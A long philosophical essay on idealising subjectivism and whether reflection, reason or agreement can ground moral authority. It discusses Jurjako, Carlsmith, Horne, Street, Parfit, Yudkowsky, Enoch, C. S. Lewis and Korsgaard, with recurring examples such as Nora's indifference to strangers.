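In *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2024), Marko Jurjako argues that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if she is disposed to do it on the basis of that fact in conditions where she is rational. He does not assume that all rational people would agree. He defends both a revisionary and a non-revisionary answer to Enoch. In 2026 the journal *Prolegomena* published criticisms of the book by Attila Tanyi, Yifan Sun, Voin Milevski and Regan Reitsma, with Jurjako's replies.

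The revisionary answer relies on an analogy with colour. Grass seems green whether or not anyone can see it, but some philosophers argue that the science of vision gives us reason to think that being green is a matter of looking a certain way to normal perceivers in normal light. Jurjako proposes a similar revision for reasons. Tanyi objects that nothing important changes if colours depend on perceivers, whereas reasons that depended on our responses might not be reasons at all. Jurjako replies that his account explains reasons in terms of rationality, which he does not try to reduce to something wholly non-normative.

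Sun argues that a revision should preserve whatever gives people a reason to engage in a practice, and worries that moral talk may lose its point if moral reasons no longer apply to everyone regardless of what they want. Jurjako suspects that moral practices would survive, because people are social creatures and usually have good reasons of their own to follow shared rules, but he admits that he knows of no studies that test this. He may be right, but that would not help Nora's sister, who wants to say something about Nora that holds even if Nora has no such reasons.

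Jurjako's non-revisionary answer is that ordinary people may not think of values as independent of them. He cites studies in which people's answers do not clearly favour the view that values are independent. Tanyi doubts that quick answers from people who have not thought about the question tell us much, and Sun thinks the results are neutral. Jurjako replies that newer studies collect more considered judgements, and that neutral results are enough for him because he only needs to show that ordinary talk about reasons does not *require* independent values. Neutral results are compatible with his account, but they give it little support because they do not show that people already think as subjectivists do.

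Milevski worries that if correct judgements are just those a rational person would make, there is no independent way to tell which judgements are correct. Jurjako replies that what reasons are is a separate question from how we discover them. People can find out whether a leaf is green even if being green depends on how leaves look to normal perceivers. This works for colour because we can usually identify a normal perceiver without first deciding which leaves are green. But it is harder to decide whether Harriet is rational without first taking a view on whether her wish should override her sadistic desire.

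Jurjako's main argument for idealising is that people must be able to be wrong about their reasons, so what seems to be a reason must differ from what is one. This does not explain why information and careful thought should determine the difference, since a theory based on the desires people would have under hypnosis would also allow for mistakes.

Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, argues that a simpler subjectivism does not need idealised agents. He thinks any basic desire a person actually has can give her a reason, though other considerations may defeat it. On a similar approach that Donald Hubin developed in 1996, facts are relevant only because they determine what would satisfy a person's basic desires. The man with the petrol basically wants the pleasure of a gin and tonic, and petrol will not give him that, so there is no need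 to ask what he would want if he knew more.

This avoids Enoch's question about why idealised desires should matter, but it also limits the mistakes people can make. If Denny's basic desires favour the piano, feeling differently after imagining the dying children would not show that he is wrong to buy it. If Harriet's desire to see her co-worker suffer is basic, she has some reason to cause that suffering.

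Reitsma's other objection is that Jurjako does not properly address the experiences that make realism attractive, in which something seems to demand a response from us and this does not feel like a matter of our own desires. Jurjako answers the realist's intuitions with Sun's example of phoning his mother, asking what makes it true that Sun has a reason to phone her and Jurjako does not. The natural answer is that Sun cares about her, and he might have no such reason if she had treated him cruelly. This example favours subjectivism because the reason depends on a relationship. It is less persuasive about the man with the broken wrist, who seems to need help whether or not anyone cares about him.

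### Galaxy Joe

Even if subjectivists are entitled to idealise, they have to say which procedure counts. Many require full information, and Carlsmith points out that no human brain could hold it. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy.

Galaxy Joe describes his ideal world, which is full of light bouncing between tiny, mirror-like machines. The machines compute something humans have no concept for. He says it is a bit like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and thinks it is probably not conscious. Carlsmith would be happier with a world of puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe tells him choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

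Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he became him, but he still cannot tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong. Requiring galaxy Joe to keep Carlsmith's values as he learns more would not solve this problem. On this theory, Carlsmith's values are whatever the right idealised self would value, so we cannot use them to decide which self is the right one. Carlsmith also asks whether someone deciding whether to put a dog to sleep should consult an all-knowing version of the dog. Few people would think so, and a person may differ from galaxy Joe as much as the dog differs from its all-knowing version.

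The same doubt arises in less exotic cases. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad arguments but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do this to her. If her idealisation includes reading it, egoism may be what is valuable relative to her. She now thinks of the change as brainwashing, although after reading the novel she would say it had opened her eyes.

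An influence fails one test if it would have worked whatever its content. A speaker who could persuade people of anything seems untrustworthy for this reason. But the novel passes, because it changes people through its content. Some ordinary attachments fail, since a person who loves her home town would probably have loved a different one if she had grown up there. A realist could instead ask whether egoism is true. A subjectivist has to find the fault in how the novel changes people, without relying on the claim that altruism is better.

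### Choosing the procedure

Carlsmith considers three ways of specifying the right procedure. One is to look for a procedure that is right for everyone, whatever their attitudes, and the most plausible candidate is full information. This has some appeal, because someone with full information knows everything there is to learn about the world. But information alone did not settle which judgement Giovanni should give up, and people who learn the same things in a different order may end up with different values. Carlsmith calls this the problem of indeterminacy. Requiring empathy or calm as well might narrow the results, but a subjectivist then has to explain why calm is better than passion without assuming that calm leads to better values.

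The right procedure for reflection might instead be the one a person now favours. But some people have no settled view about how to reflect, and others would choose a procedure that locked in their present prejudices before they learned anything that might challenge them. If a person's preference determines the right procedure, they cannot be mistaken about how to reflect, although they can be mistaken about almost everything else they value.

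It is circular to choose a procedure by asking what these people would choose if they were idealised, since we would first need to know which kind of idealisation to use. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that cannot agree on a voting method to vote on it by the best method. It is also not enough that a person approves of a procedure after going through it, since a successful brainwasher could make his victims grateful, just as the egoist is glad to have read the novel.

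Adding more checks does not solve the problem either. Suppose ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, and another ten copies have to approve each step. Carlsmith asks why there should not be a hundred copies, or a third group to check the second. In everyday life people stop when they run out of time, but if the result is supposed to determine what is valuable, any stopping point seems arbitrary.

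Perhaps all reasonable procedures would eventually lead to the same values. Even if they didn't, they might agree on enough. Nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald, but some men clearly are bald. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks hardly any of his plausible ideal selves would want to torture cats or spend their lives eating bricks. So he can be mistaken about some things even if there is no fact about which ideal self is the right one. This seems enough for the brother if nearly all his ideal selves would want him to stop drinking, but it is not enough for Giovanni, whose two reflections disagree about most of what he does with his money.

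Some people argue that we should act as if reflection procedures converge, because if they do, someone who sticks to her present convictions may miss the right answer, and if they don't, she loses nothing by deferring to reflection. One reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that this is reasonable only for people who are unsure what they value. Someone with firm convictions could lose a lot by giving up something she cares about for the result of an arbitrary procedure. The objection is good because a subjectivist who thinks several results are equally acceptable relative to her has no reason to treat her present convictions as worthless.

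### Passivity and Horne's proposal

Carlsmith's third problem is passivity. He adapts a distinction from the philosopher Ruth Chang between discovering what one's values are and actively committing oneself to something. An idealising subjectivist may treat her ideal self much as a realist treats moral facts, as something that already exists for her to discover. But suppose that she ought to do whatever she would do with full information, and that she now has full information. If she asks what she ought to do, the answer is whatever she would do. But what she would do is try to do what she ought, so the reasoning is circular, and at some point she has to make a decision.

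This loop does not affect every version of the view. If value depends on what a person would *desire*, she may simply find that she has a desire, without first working out what she ought to desire. But Carlsmith thinks this passivity is also a problem. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. In answer, Carlsmith writes that the friend could reject that self, because "your counterfactual self does not bind you." What the friend would value under certain conditions is a fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

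On this approach, hypothetical selves are more like advisers. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere and see what other people's lives are like, and he would usually take its advice. He would trust it less if it became so intelligent that he could no longer understand it. This approach leaves Carlsmith free to ignore galaxy Joe, but it also makes it harder to say that someone is mistaken about what to value, because the brother can listen to all his ideal selves and still have another whisky.

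Horne, who also defends a form of subjectivism, gives the actual self a similar freedom but keeps more of the ideal selves' authority. In Horne's example, Greenie wants health, good relationships, interesting work and, above all, to protect the environment. One ideal version of Greenie might be a conservationist, another a climate scientist and a third an investor in green technology. A fourth might be an eco-terrorist, because subjectivists cannot exclude terrorism just by calling it objectively wrong. All four are fully informed and consistent, but they want Greenie to live in very different ways.

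Horne objects to following the ideal self who is most like the actual Greenie, because this gives too much importance to Greenie's present values, which the procedure was supposed to improve. All the ideal selves developed from the same starting point, so none has a better claim to be Greenie just because it has changed less.

Horne also considers letting the ideal selves vote. In one method, each self ranks the options, and with three options gives two points to the first, one to the second and none to the third. Suppose that three selves vote as follows:

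| Option | First self | Second self | Third self | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Investment | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Climate science | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Horne expects that a better voting method could deal with problems such as this inconclusive vote, but thinks voting has a more serious disadvantage. Subjectivists want a person's reasons to be closely connected with what can motivate her, and the winning option might have little to do with anything Greenie now cares about.

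Horne therefore proposes that the actual self choose which ideal self to trust. For Greenie, deciding what to do is partly deciding what kind of person to become. This fits how many people make important choices. Someone unsure whether to have children often cannot settle the question by learning more, because she can see that she would be glad of either life once she was living it.

Under Horne's proposal, a person can still be mistaken. If all the brother's ideal selves would want him to stop drinking, he makes a mistake by having another whisky. But if one of them knows about his liver and his daughter and still thinks the drinking is worth it, he may choose to trust that one. The proposal also leaves Greenie free to follow the eco-terrorist, unless something other than her own values rules this out.

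So far we have assumed that careful reflection would leave Nora indifferent to strangers. If she is more like Giovanni, some of her ideal selves might care about strangers while others did not. Her sister could then encourage her to become the version of herself who crosses the road, and Nora could choose to. But Nora would be equally free to trust an indifferent self, so her sister still could not truly say that Nora ought to care.

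## Whether reflection has the authority that God and the Forms were meant to have

If neither God, the Forms nor an ideal observer has authority over what Nora values, she may conclude that her own reflective values settle what she should value. She would then be giving authority to a hypothetical version of herself, and her sister can ask where that authority comes from.

According to the parity objection, anyone who asks why God's approval should bind her can ask the same about the approval of a hypothetical self. Suppose a believer tells Nora's brother that God wants him to stop drinking, and a psychologist tells him that he would want to stop if he knew more and thought more clearly. The brother can ask both of them why he should care. An atheist who thinks the believer has to answer that question should think the psychologist has to answer it too.

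In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky extends his point about the stone tablet to a great light in the sky, saying that following the light would still be a person's own decision. But if the brother received a letter from his fully informed self, following the letter would also be his own decision.

A subjectivist cannot reject the appeal to God on the ground that God does not exist, because the brother's reflective self does not exist either. She can appeal to a fact about what that self *would* want, but Bass also appealed to facts about what a loving God would want. The believer has the further advantage of being able to recommend God as loving and wise. The subjectivist cannot recommend the reflective self as good without circularity. She can say only that it is informed and consistent, and a sadist could be both.

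### Why a person might defer to her reflective self

The most natural answer is that reflection has authority because the reflective self is one's own. If the brother stops drinking because he would want to on reflection, nobody else is imposing values on him. But his craving for whisky is also his own, so ownership cannot explain why his reflective values should override it. And when a dispute is about what Nora owes to other people, the fact that the judge is a version of Nora looks like a reason to want a different judge.

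Another answer is that people cannot avoid reflection. If the brother asks whether he should trust it, he has already started reflecting. Yudkowsky similarly argues that people who distrust the human mind because evolution produced it are using human minds to reach that verdict. He advises people to examine each part of their morality using the rest, because they have nothing better. Enoch's argument for moral facts also relies on the claim that nobody can rationally give up deliberating, though *Robust realism* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, asks what that claim means.

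Even if nobody can avoid deliberating, people deliberate with the judgements they have now, while step 5 gives authority to the result of a procedure that nobody has carried out. Someone checking a long sum has to rely on her own arithmetic, but this does not make whatever total she would eventually write down the correct one.

She could also decide to defer to her reflective self. Horne gives the actual self this choice, and Carlsmith allows people to treat the verdicts of their hypothetical selves as more or less authoritative. This explains where the authority comes from, but also makes it easy to escape. The brother could decide to defer in the morning and change his mind by evening. If a decision is enough, a man who decides to defer to scripture also gives it authority over himself, whether or not God exists. Someone who never makes such a decision has no reason to accept step 5.

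A subjectivist might settle for the weaker claim that reflective values are a useful standard for finding certain mistakes. That claim is true, since the brother may well want to know that he would regret his drinking. But people can also judge Nora by whether she helps those in pain, and she needs a further argument to show that this standard does not apply to her.

### Caligula, Clippy and pain on Tuesdays

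Nora's reflective values are only a little disappointing, but philosophers also consider agents whose reflective values are terrible. Sharon Street discusses an "ideally coherent Caligula", named after the notoriously cruel Roman emperor. Carlsmith describes him as wanting only to make other people suffer as much as possible. He has no false beliefs, his values are consistent, and further thought would not change them. If his reflective values are the only standard for him, he ought to torture people.

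Clippy is a hypothetical AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would keep this goal after any amount of reflection. Carlsmith imagines a person and Clippy reaching an empty planet at the same time. The person wants to fill it with love and joy, Clippy wants to turn it into paperclips, and neither will share, so they fight. On a subjectivist view, a neutral observer would see no more at stake than in a fight between Clippy and Staply, an AI system that wants staples. Carlsmith thinks Clippy may be too alien for people to judge in terms of right and wrong, which makes Caligula the harder case.

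Derek Parfit's best-known example is of someone who harms only himself. The man cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he does not care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be just as bad as on any other day and that he will be the one who feels it. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less. He later used similar cases in a general argument:

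1. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony.
2. If reasons depended only on what a person would want after informed and consistent reflection, someone who would not want to avoid future agony would have no such reason.
3. So reasons do not depend only on what a person would want on reflection.

Subjectivists have to reject the first premise. Street defends rejecting it in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), arguing that the man seems less irrational once we imagine him in detail. Richard Chappell summarizes her argument and replies to it in "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009).

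Perhaps the man is indifferent only to *future* Tuesdays and starts to care about each one when it begins. On Monday he schedules a painful operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he tries desperately to cancel it. Street compares the earlier and later stages of his life to enemies at war. It is almost as if a different person took over his body every Tuesday, and the Monday self seems to be mistreating another person more than reasoning badly.

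Or perhaps he remains indifferent to pain on Tuesdays themselves. Street calls this man Indy. When he is in pain on a Tuesday, he stays calm, like a Buddhist monk on hot coals, and does not suffer as other people would, so it seems sensible for him to have his operations on Tuesdays.

Chappell objects that Indy does not really care which day it is. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that pain had stopped bothering him and work out that it must be Tuesday. He prefers to have pain when it will not make him suffer. To test whether the day itself matters to Indy, Chappell offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine will produce the experiences and can make him believe on Tuesday that it is Wednesday, so that he does not become calm. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays. If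 he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

Chappell is right that Street made the man more reasonable by changing what he experiences. His reply does not prove that the man in the original case is irrational, because it relies on an intuition that Street could reject. But she would have to reject it even though the man will scream on Tuesday just as anyone else would. Most people are surer that he has a reason to avoid this pain than they are of any theory of reasons.

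If Parfit is right about the man's own agony, step 5 is false, but it does not follow that Nora has a reason to care about anyone else's. She already wants to avoid her own. Parfit also thought that people have reasons to prevent other people's agony, and the two claims have similar support, since both reasons come from what agony is like. Nora could accept the first claim and reject the second, but she would then have to explain why it matters whose agony it is.

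Street has also used strange agents to argue against realists. There could be countless coherent agents, including one who cares only about counting blades of grass. She argues that if moral truth does not depend on what anyone values, insisting that we are the ones who recognise it is like insisting, without evidence, that we have won the New York lottery. A realist can reply that every ticket in a fair lottery has the same chance of winning, but nothing shows that concern about pain and concern about grass are equally likely to be correct. This disagreement continues the dispute over Street's evolutionary dilemma, and neither outcome supports step 5. Even if we could never discover independent moral truths, that would not give Caligula's reflective values any authority.

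### Yudkowsky's account of "right"

Yudkowsky tries to avoid the conclusion about Caligula by explaining what people mean by "right". He begins with a simple machine for saving children from trains. It works backwards from outcomes in which the child lives, labelling whatever leads to them. If pressing a button would pull a string, which would flip a switch and stop the train, the machine labels all three actions. Yudkowsky thinks "should" works similarly in human minds, but with a far longer list of things that matter, including survival, happiness, justice and control over one's own life. The list also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind if she heard them, and nobody can write all of it out.

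Yudkowsky thinks an act can really be right, because whether it meets the standard is a matter of fact. The label "right" does not stand for an extra ingredient in the world. Similarly, if 17 apples are divided into groups of five, it is a fact about the apples that two are left over, although nobody could find their "remainder" with a microscope.

He then distinguishes two ways of using a word. "Sexy" can mean attractive to whoever is judging, so what counts as sexy varies from person to person, or it can refer to one particular standard of attractiveness. Yudkowsky uses "right" in the second way. Obert's pill would therefore not make murder right, even though it would make him want to murder people, because "right" would still refer to his present standard. On Yudkowsky's account, it is not right for Caligula to torture people, whatever Caligula would want on reflection.

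This lets Nora's sister say something true without needing God or a Form. If the standard she calls "right" includes concern for strangers, then "Nora ought to care" is true when she says it, whatever Nora values on reflection.

Carlsmith objects that Clippy can make the same move. Clippy could use "good" to refer to a fixed standard on which only paperclips matter. It would then be true, in Clippy's language, that making paperclips is good and would still be good if Clippy came to love joy instead. Carlsmith thinks Clippy can make an exact counterpart of any claim we make about ourselves in this way. Fixing the reference of "right" explains why we could not make murder right by changing our desires, but it does not show that our standard has more authority than Clippy's.

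Yudkowsky would probably accept this. He holds that no moral argument could persuade every possible mind, and he asks why anyone would want a source of morality outside humanity. He expects people with normal brains to agree on a good deal, but he does not rely on it. If three people find a pie and one of them, a psychopath, insists on having all of it, Yudkowsky says that fairness is still each person getting a third, even though they don't all think so. This position is coherent, but it gives up the impartial authority that God and the Forms were supposed to provide. Nora can agree that she is not doing what her sister calls "right" and still ask why she should use her sister's word.

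*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) raises a related problem using Horgan and Timmons's planet, where people use moral words as we do but for different properties. A visitor might learn both what she ought to do and what she ought to do in the inhabitants' sense, and she would still have to decide which to act on. The comments argue that knowing what we ought to do, in any sense of "ought", leaves open what to do, perhaps whatever the metaphysics. If so, realists face the parity objection too, and Parfit may not escape it by talking about reasons, as the example of schmeasons suggested.

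### Telling someone he is mistaken and telling him to stop

Carlsmith thinks subjectivists also miss something about how people respond to cruelty. He imagines some bored men who seek out a homeless man they find annoying, find him shivering on cardboard, push him down and kick him until something in his ribs breaks. Carlsmith imagines coming across them and saying "Stop." He would not be reporting that he dislikes what they are doing, threatening to punish them, or advising them that they would regret it if they understood themselves better.

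A subjectivist can often find a mistake in what cruel people do. One subjectivist told Carlsmith that the Nazis really wanted physical and emotional security, and that better-informed versions of them would not have endorsed what they did. Even if this is true, it depends on a lucky fact about the Nazis that would not hold for Caligula. Carlsmith's more important point is that telling people about such a mistake is different from telling them to stop.

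He borrows a distinction between counsel and command that Stephen Darwall, an American philosopher, took from Thomas Hobbes. If someone is standing on your foot, you can counsel him by explaining that he would prefer the world in which he moved. You can also command him to get off, and you normally have the authority to do so. Not every serious mistake gives other people this authority. If Bob refuses chemotherapy that he would want on reflection, his friends may urge him to have it, but they do not seem to have the authority to order him to. The men in the alley are not entitled to the same freedom from command, even if Bob's mistake is as serious by his standards as theirs is by theirs.

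This also creates a problem for realists. Suppose the universe contained a true ranking of outcomes by how much pleasure they involved. Someone could then correctly tell the men that they were failing to maximise pleasure, but Carlsmith points out that this would still be advice. The ranking would make the men mistaken, but it would not by itself explain what gives anyone the authority to tell them to stop.

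A realist can add moral facts, for example that the homeless man has a right to be left alone and that anyone may demand that others respect it. Carlsmith accepts that objective values would give realists more to work with. But a realist who adds these facts concedes Carlsmith's point, because the authority then comes from facts about what people may demand of each other, which a ranking of outcomes does not include.

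The distinction helps clarify what Nora's sister could demand. Nobody can start caring on command, so "you ought to care" is odd as an order. But Nora can cross the road straight away. The man with the broken wrist could tell her to help him, and she might be obliged to, even if nobody could require her to care about his pain.

### Enoch's argument about compromise

In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics*, Enoch contrasts an argument about whether bitter chocolate is better than milk chocolate with one about whether human beings affect the climate. In the first, people seem to be stating their own preferences, while in the second they are trying to find out what is true. If moral disagreements were only clashes between people's values, perhaps people should settle them by compromise, as friends do when they want to eat at different restaurants. Enoch thinks this would have unacceptable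 results.

Enoch first made the argument about compromise in *How Objectivity Matters* (2010) and repeated it in his book a year later. Two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one wants to see a film and the other wants to play tennis. Neither should simply insist, so they should take turns or toss a coin. But if they disagree about whether to do something that will cause dogs serious pain, the friend who thinks it is wrong should not agree to toss a coin. He argues roughly as follows.

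1. Suppose that moral judgements only report preferences, like a preference for tennis over the cinema.
2. Then moral conflicts are just conflicts between preferences.
3. In a conflict between preferences, people should accept an impartial solution, and it is wrong for them to stand their ground.
4. So in a moral conflict, people should accept an impartial solution.
5. But in moral conflicts people may often stand their ground, and sometimes they must.
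6. So moral judgements do not only report preferences.

Enoch admits that nobody holds the crude view in step 1, but thinks the argument extends to more sophisticated theories that make moral truth depend on people's responses. The *Robust realism* handout gives a reason to doubt this: a defender of such a theory can say that moral attitudes, unlike a liking for tennis, answer to features of the things they are about. A determined opponent of realism could also reject step 5, although few people would want to decide what happens to the dogs by tossing a coin.

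Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, mainly attack step 3. If you have two watches and I want both, you do not owe me one. If I want more stars in the sky and you do not, neither of us is under pressure to become indifferent. Compromise seems right in the tennis case because both friends want most of all to be together, and each risks losing that by insisting. The same pressure appears in moral disputes when people need to act together. Two rescuers who can save a child only if they agree on a method should toss a coin, even if each thinks a different method is morally slightly better.

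Enoch allows exceptions to step 3 but still thinks that conflicts of preference and moral conflicts really differ. Manne and Sobel suggest that what matters is how important it is for someone to get her way. They test this with pairs of cases that are as similar as possible, except that one conflict is about preferences and the other about morality.

| Conflict of preference | Moral conflict | Manne and Sobel's judgement |
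|---|---|---|
| One friend wants to see a film, the other to play tennis | One friend thinks it is morally better to help an amateur film society, the other to help give tennis lessons to troubled young people | Neither should insist in either case |
| One friend wants to torture a dog, the other to play tennis | One friend thinks hurting dogs is permissible, the other thinks it is wrong | The friend who opposes the cruelty may insist in both cases |
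| Jack wants shrimp in the meals he shares with Jill, who finds it disgusting | Jack wants shrimp in the meals he shares with Jill, who thinks eating it is wrong | Jill may insist in both cases |

Their cases are persuasive, particularly the last pair. Jack and Jill have equally strong preferences, yet Jill may refuse because being able to veto what one eats matters more than being able to eat everything one likes. So the fact that people need not compromise over cruelty to dogs does not show that moral disagreements are about independent facts.

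But Manne and Sobel's reply gives less support to step 5 of the original argument, the claim that each person's reflective values are the only standard for her. They use "important" to cover both importance to a particular person and impersonal importance, and they admit that a crude subjectivist, who has only the first kind, may face a problem from the start. Torture is extremely important to Caligula. If importance to a person were enough, he could refuse to give way as firmly as his victims could. They also suggest that a well-informed preference need not give way equally to a badly informed one, but Caligula's preferences are fully informed. To treat him differently from his victims, a subjectivist has to rely on values that he does not share.

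### C. S. Lewis on inherited morality

The British writer C. S. Lewis thought that any attempt to justify values from outside morality would fail. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943) he used the Chinese word "Tao" for a moral law that he believed cultures around the world had recognised, and he collected quotations from many of them to illustrate it. He argued that nothing outside this inherited morality, such as instinct, could replace it as a foundation for values. An instinct to protect our children does not show that we *ought* to protect them, unless we already assume that we ought to follow that instinct.

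The same argument applies to reflective values. Nora would remain indifferent after full reflection, but this is a fact about her psychology. To conclude that she *ought* to be guided by that indifference, she also needs to value following her reflective self. If Lewis is right, that value could come only from the morality she already has, which may well include concern for strangers.

In an essay that discusses Lewis's book, Carlsmith distinguishes a modest reading of this claim from a stronger one. On the modest reading, people who argue about morality have to start by trusting some of their moral intuitions. Yudkowsky agrees, although he thinks morality comes from human minds. But Lewis sometimes seems to make the stronger claim that traditional morality as a whole has absolute authority, and that only people who have grasped its spirit may change it. The argument about instinct does not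 support this, because someone who has to start from inherited beliefs can still use some of them to reject others, as opponents of slavery did.

Lewis also thought that people learn to recognise moral truth partly by having their emotions trained from childhood. If he was right, full information and careful reasoning might not make up for Nora's upbringing, which never taught her to respond to strangers. Her reflective values would then reflect that upbringing, and they are not obviously the values she ought to have.

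In the last part of the book Lewis imagines a generation with the power to decide what all later generations will value, led by people he calls the conditioners. A Roman father who believes it is noble to die for one's country, and teaches his son so, passes on something he thinks binds them both. A father who teaches it without believing it, because the belief is useful to him, treats his son as a poultry-keeper treats chickens. Lewis thought the conditioners would all be like the second father. They could not use duty to choose which values to produce, because they would already be deciding whether duty itself should survive.

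Lewis concluded that without belief in objective value, all rule is tyranny. Carlsmith replies that even if this were true, it would only make the absence of objective values more frightening, not show that they exist. He also argues that people who give up objective values can still judge by their own. If they could make themselves love cruelty, for example, they could refuse because they love joy and do not want a world without it. They would be using their love of joy to decide whether to keep it, but Carlsmith sees no confusion in that as long as they do not imagine they are consulting something beyond themselves.

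Carlsmith takes a related difficulty more seriously. If there is no independent truth about what to value, it is hard to say how teaching someone to value something new differs from manipulating her. Nora's sister may tell her stories about strangers to try to change what she cares about, rather than only to help her see what already follows from her own values. He thinks teaching and manipulation still differ in other ways, such as whether Nora agrees to the conversation and understands what her sister is trying to do, and whether her sister gives her examples or rewires her brain.

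### What people can do without Nora's agreement

Nora's sister can criticise Nora without her agreement. She can call Nora callous, which is true by ordinary standards. She can also say that Nora's indifference would have left a man lying in the road, and that she thinks less of Nora for it. Nora may answer that she has thought it all through, but that shows only that her indifference does not come from ignorance or carelessness, and her sister never claimed that it did.

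People can also refuse to go along with Nora's values. A neighbour may decide not to leave his elderly mother in her care, and her friends may stop helping her justify herself. Even if nobody outside Nora has authority over what she values, it does not follow that everyone else must respect her values. That would be a demand on other people, which would need some support besides Nora's reflective values.

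Resistance is easiest to justify when someone is hurting other people. Carlsmith imagines a Nazi who is about to kill five children. Most people think it would be permissible to shoot him, although he disagrees and would still disagree on reflection. Carlsmith then supposes that the only available weapon is a dart containing a drug that would permanently make the Nazi kind. He thinks using the dart would also be permissible, but only because the man is about to commit murder. Using it on a law-abiding woman who stacked boxes of paperclips in her garden, just because her values were strange, would not be permissible.

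Caligula's victims may fight him for the same reason, without first convincing him. He could likewise resist them, so their freedom to fight does not show that their values have an authority his lack. If they also claim to be in the right, they need moral facts or some other standard that applies to him.

Nora is much more like the woman with the paperclips than like the Nazi. She is not attacking anyone, so her sister may keep arguing with her but should not drug her to make her compassionate. But if Nora left her car blocking the road and refused to move it for the ambulance, the crew could push it aside without waiting for her to care about the man with the broken wrist.

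## Reason and agreement as sources of moral authority

The ambulance crew can push Nora's car aside without showing that she has made a mistake. Her sister thinks she has made one, and some philosophers try to explain how she could be mistaken without appealing to God, the Forms or an imaginary judge. Some, following Immanuel Kant, argue that anyone who acts for reasons is thereby committed to caring about other people. Others look for authority in what people can demand of each other or could agree to. Several of these views are forms of constructivism, which holds that moral or practical truths are whatever follows from a certain standpoint or procedure of reasoning.

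### Korsgaard's argument from acting to humanity

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard starts from a difference between people and other animals. A hungry dog that smells meat eats it, but a hungry person can notice her desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to eat. Once she has asked, she needs an answer before she can act. Korsgaard thinks that to call something a reason is to say it has survived this kind of questioning.

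Korsgaard thinks people who rely on their feelings stop questioning too early. In one of her examples, a rich man has left his money to medical research. His lawyer then finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. The lawyer would hate herself for suppressing this will. But she agrees with David Hume that people disapprove of such acts because they usually do harm, and suppressing this will would do good. So the lawyer is tempted to ignore her disapproval and do what is useful. Korsgaard asks why the lawyer should stop questioning there, since wanting to be useful is just another inclination she happens to have.

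Korsgaard's own argument goes roughly as follows.

1. A person who reflects can act only if she endorses something as a reason.
2. To endorse it, she needs a principle that she regards as her own.
3. Her principles come from her practical identities, which are descriptions under which she values herself, such as "nurse", "mother" or "friend".
4. She needs practical identities because she is human, meaning an animal that cannot act without endorsing reasons.
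5. So if she treats any practical identity as a source of reasons, she must value her own humanity.
6. So she must also value the humanity of other people.

Step 2 comes from Kant, who held that a free will needs a law but cannot take one from outside itself. Korsgaard admits that this does not yet lead to morality. A person could make it her law to act on whatever she wants at the moment, to serve her own interests over her whole life, or to do only what all rational beings could agree on. Which law she adopts depends on how she thinks of herself, and Korsgaard thinks obligations come from what a person's identities rule out. A woman who values being a nurse, for example, does not gossip about her patients, and "I'm a nurse" may be all the explanation she needs. Someone who says "I couldn't live with myself if I did that" means she would no longer be the person she values being.

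This gives Korsgaard an answer to Leff's question about who has the power to judge. People do not always do what they decide on reflection, but they feel guilt and regret when they don't. Korsgaard takes this to show that they accept that reflection has a right to govern them. She agrees with believers that obligation needs a lawgiver, but thinks the lawgiver is each person's own mind. So far, this account gives Nora obligations to her friends, because she values being a friend, but none to strangers.

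Nora could give up any one of her practical identities, but if she gave them all up, she would have no reason to do anything. Korsgaard concludes that Nora has to value being human. Critics object that something can be necessary for all value without being valuable itself. Nobody could value anything without oxygen, for example, but this gives oxygen no special dignity. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) answers that to value a person is to treat what matters to her as worth pursuing. Nora pursues her own interests just because they are hers, so she already values herself. This seems right about much of what people do, although someone absorbed in restoring an old boat may think that the boat matters rather than that she does.

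### The step to other people's humanity

Step 6 is the most disputed. Korsgaard herself says that consistency is not enough to establish it. Nora can consistently accept that a stranger's humanity gives him reasons, just as hers gives her reasons, without accepting that his humanity gives her any. Similarly, two runners in a race each have a reason to win, but neither has a reason to help the other.

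Korsgaard answers that reasons are public in the way that the meanings of words are. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that nobody could have a language that other people could not possibly understand. On Korsgaard's reading, this is because its speaker could never use a word wrongly. She thinks that reasons cannot be private in this way either, and points out how hard it is to ignore other people. Someone who hears her name called in the street feels that she owes an explanation if she keeps walking. When a student asks to see a teacher, they look together for a time that suits both of them, rather than each deciding privately and hoping that the decisions match.

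These examples show that people can share reasons and often do, but not that Nora has to. A chess player can understand why her opponent wants to trap her queen without adopting his aim, and Nora can understand the injured man's reason for wanting help in the same way. Korsgaard expects an egoist to object that she has described only the psychological fact that people find it hard to resist one another.

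She replies with an argument from Thomas Nagel. Suppose a man is tormenting a stranger, who asks how he would like it if someone did that to him. The man realises that he would resent it and would think his tormentor had an obligation to stop because he objected. But if his objection would create an obligation just because he is a person, then the stranger's objection creates one too.

This is a better argument because it starts from something the tormentor already believes, but it is less effective against Nora. If she were lying in the road and a stranger walked past, she might wish he had stopped but not think he owed it to her. So the argument may bind only people who make claims on strangers.

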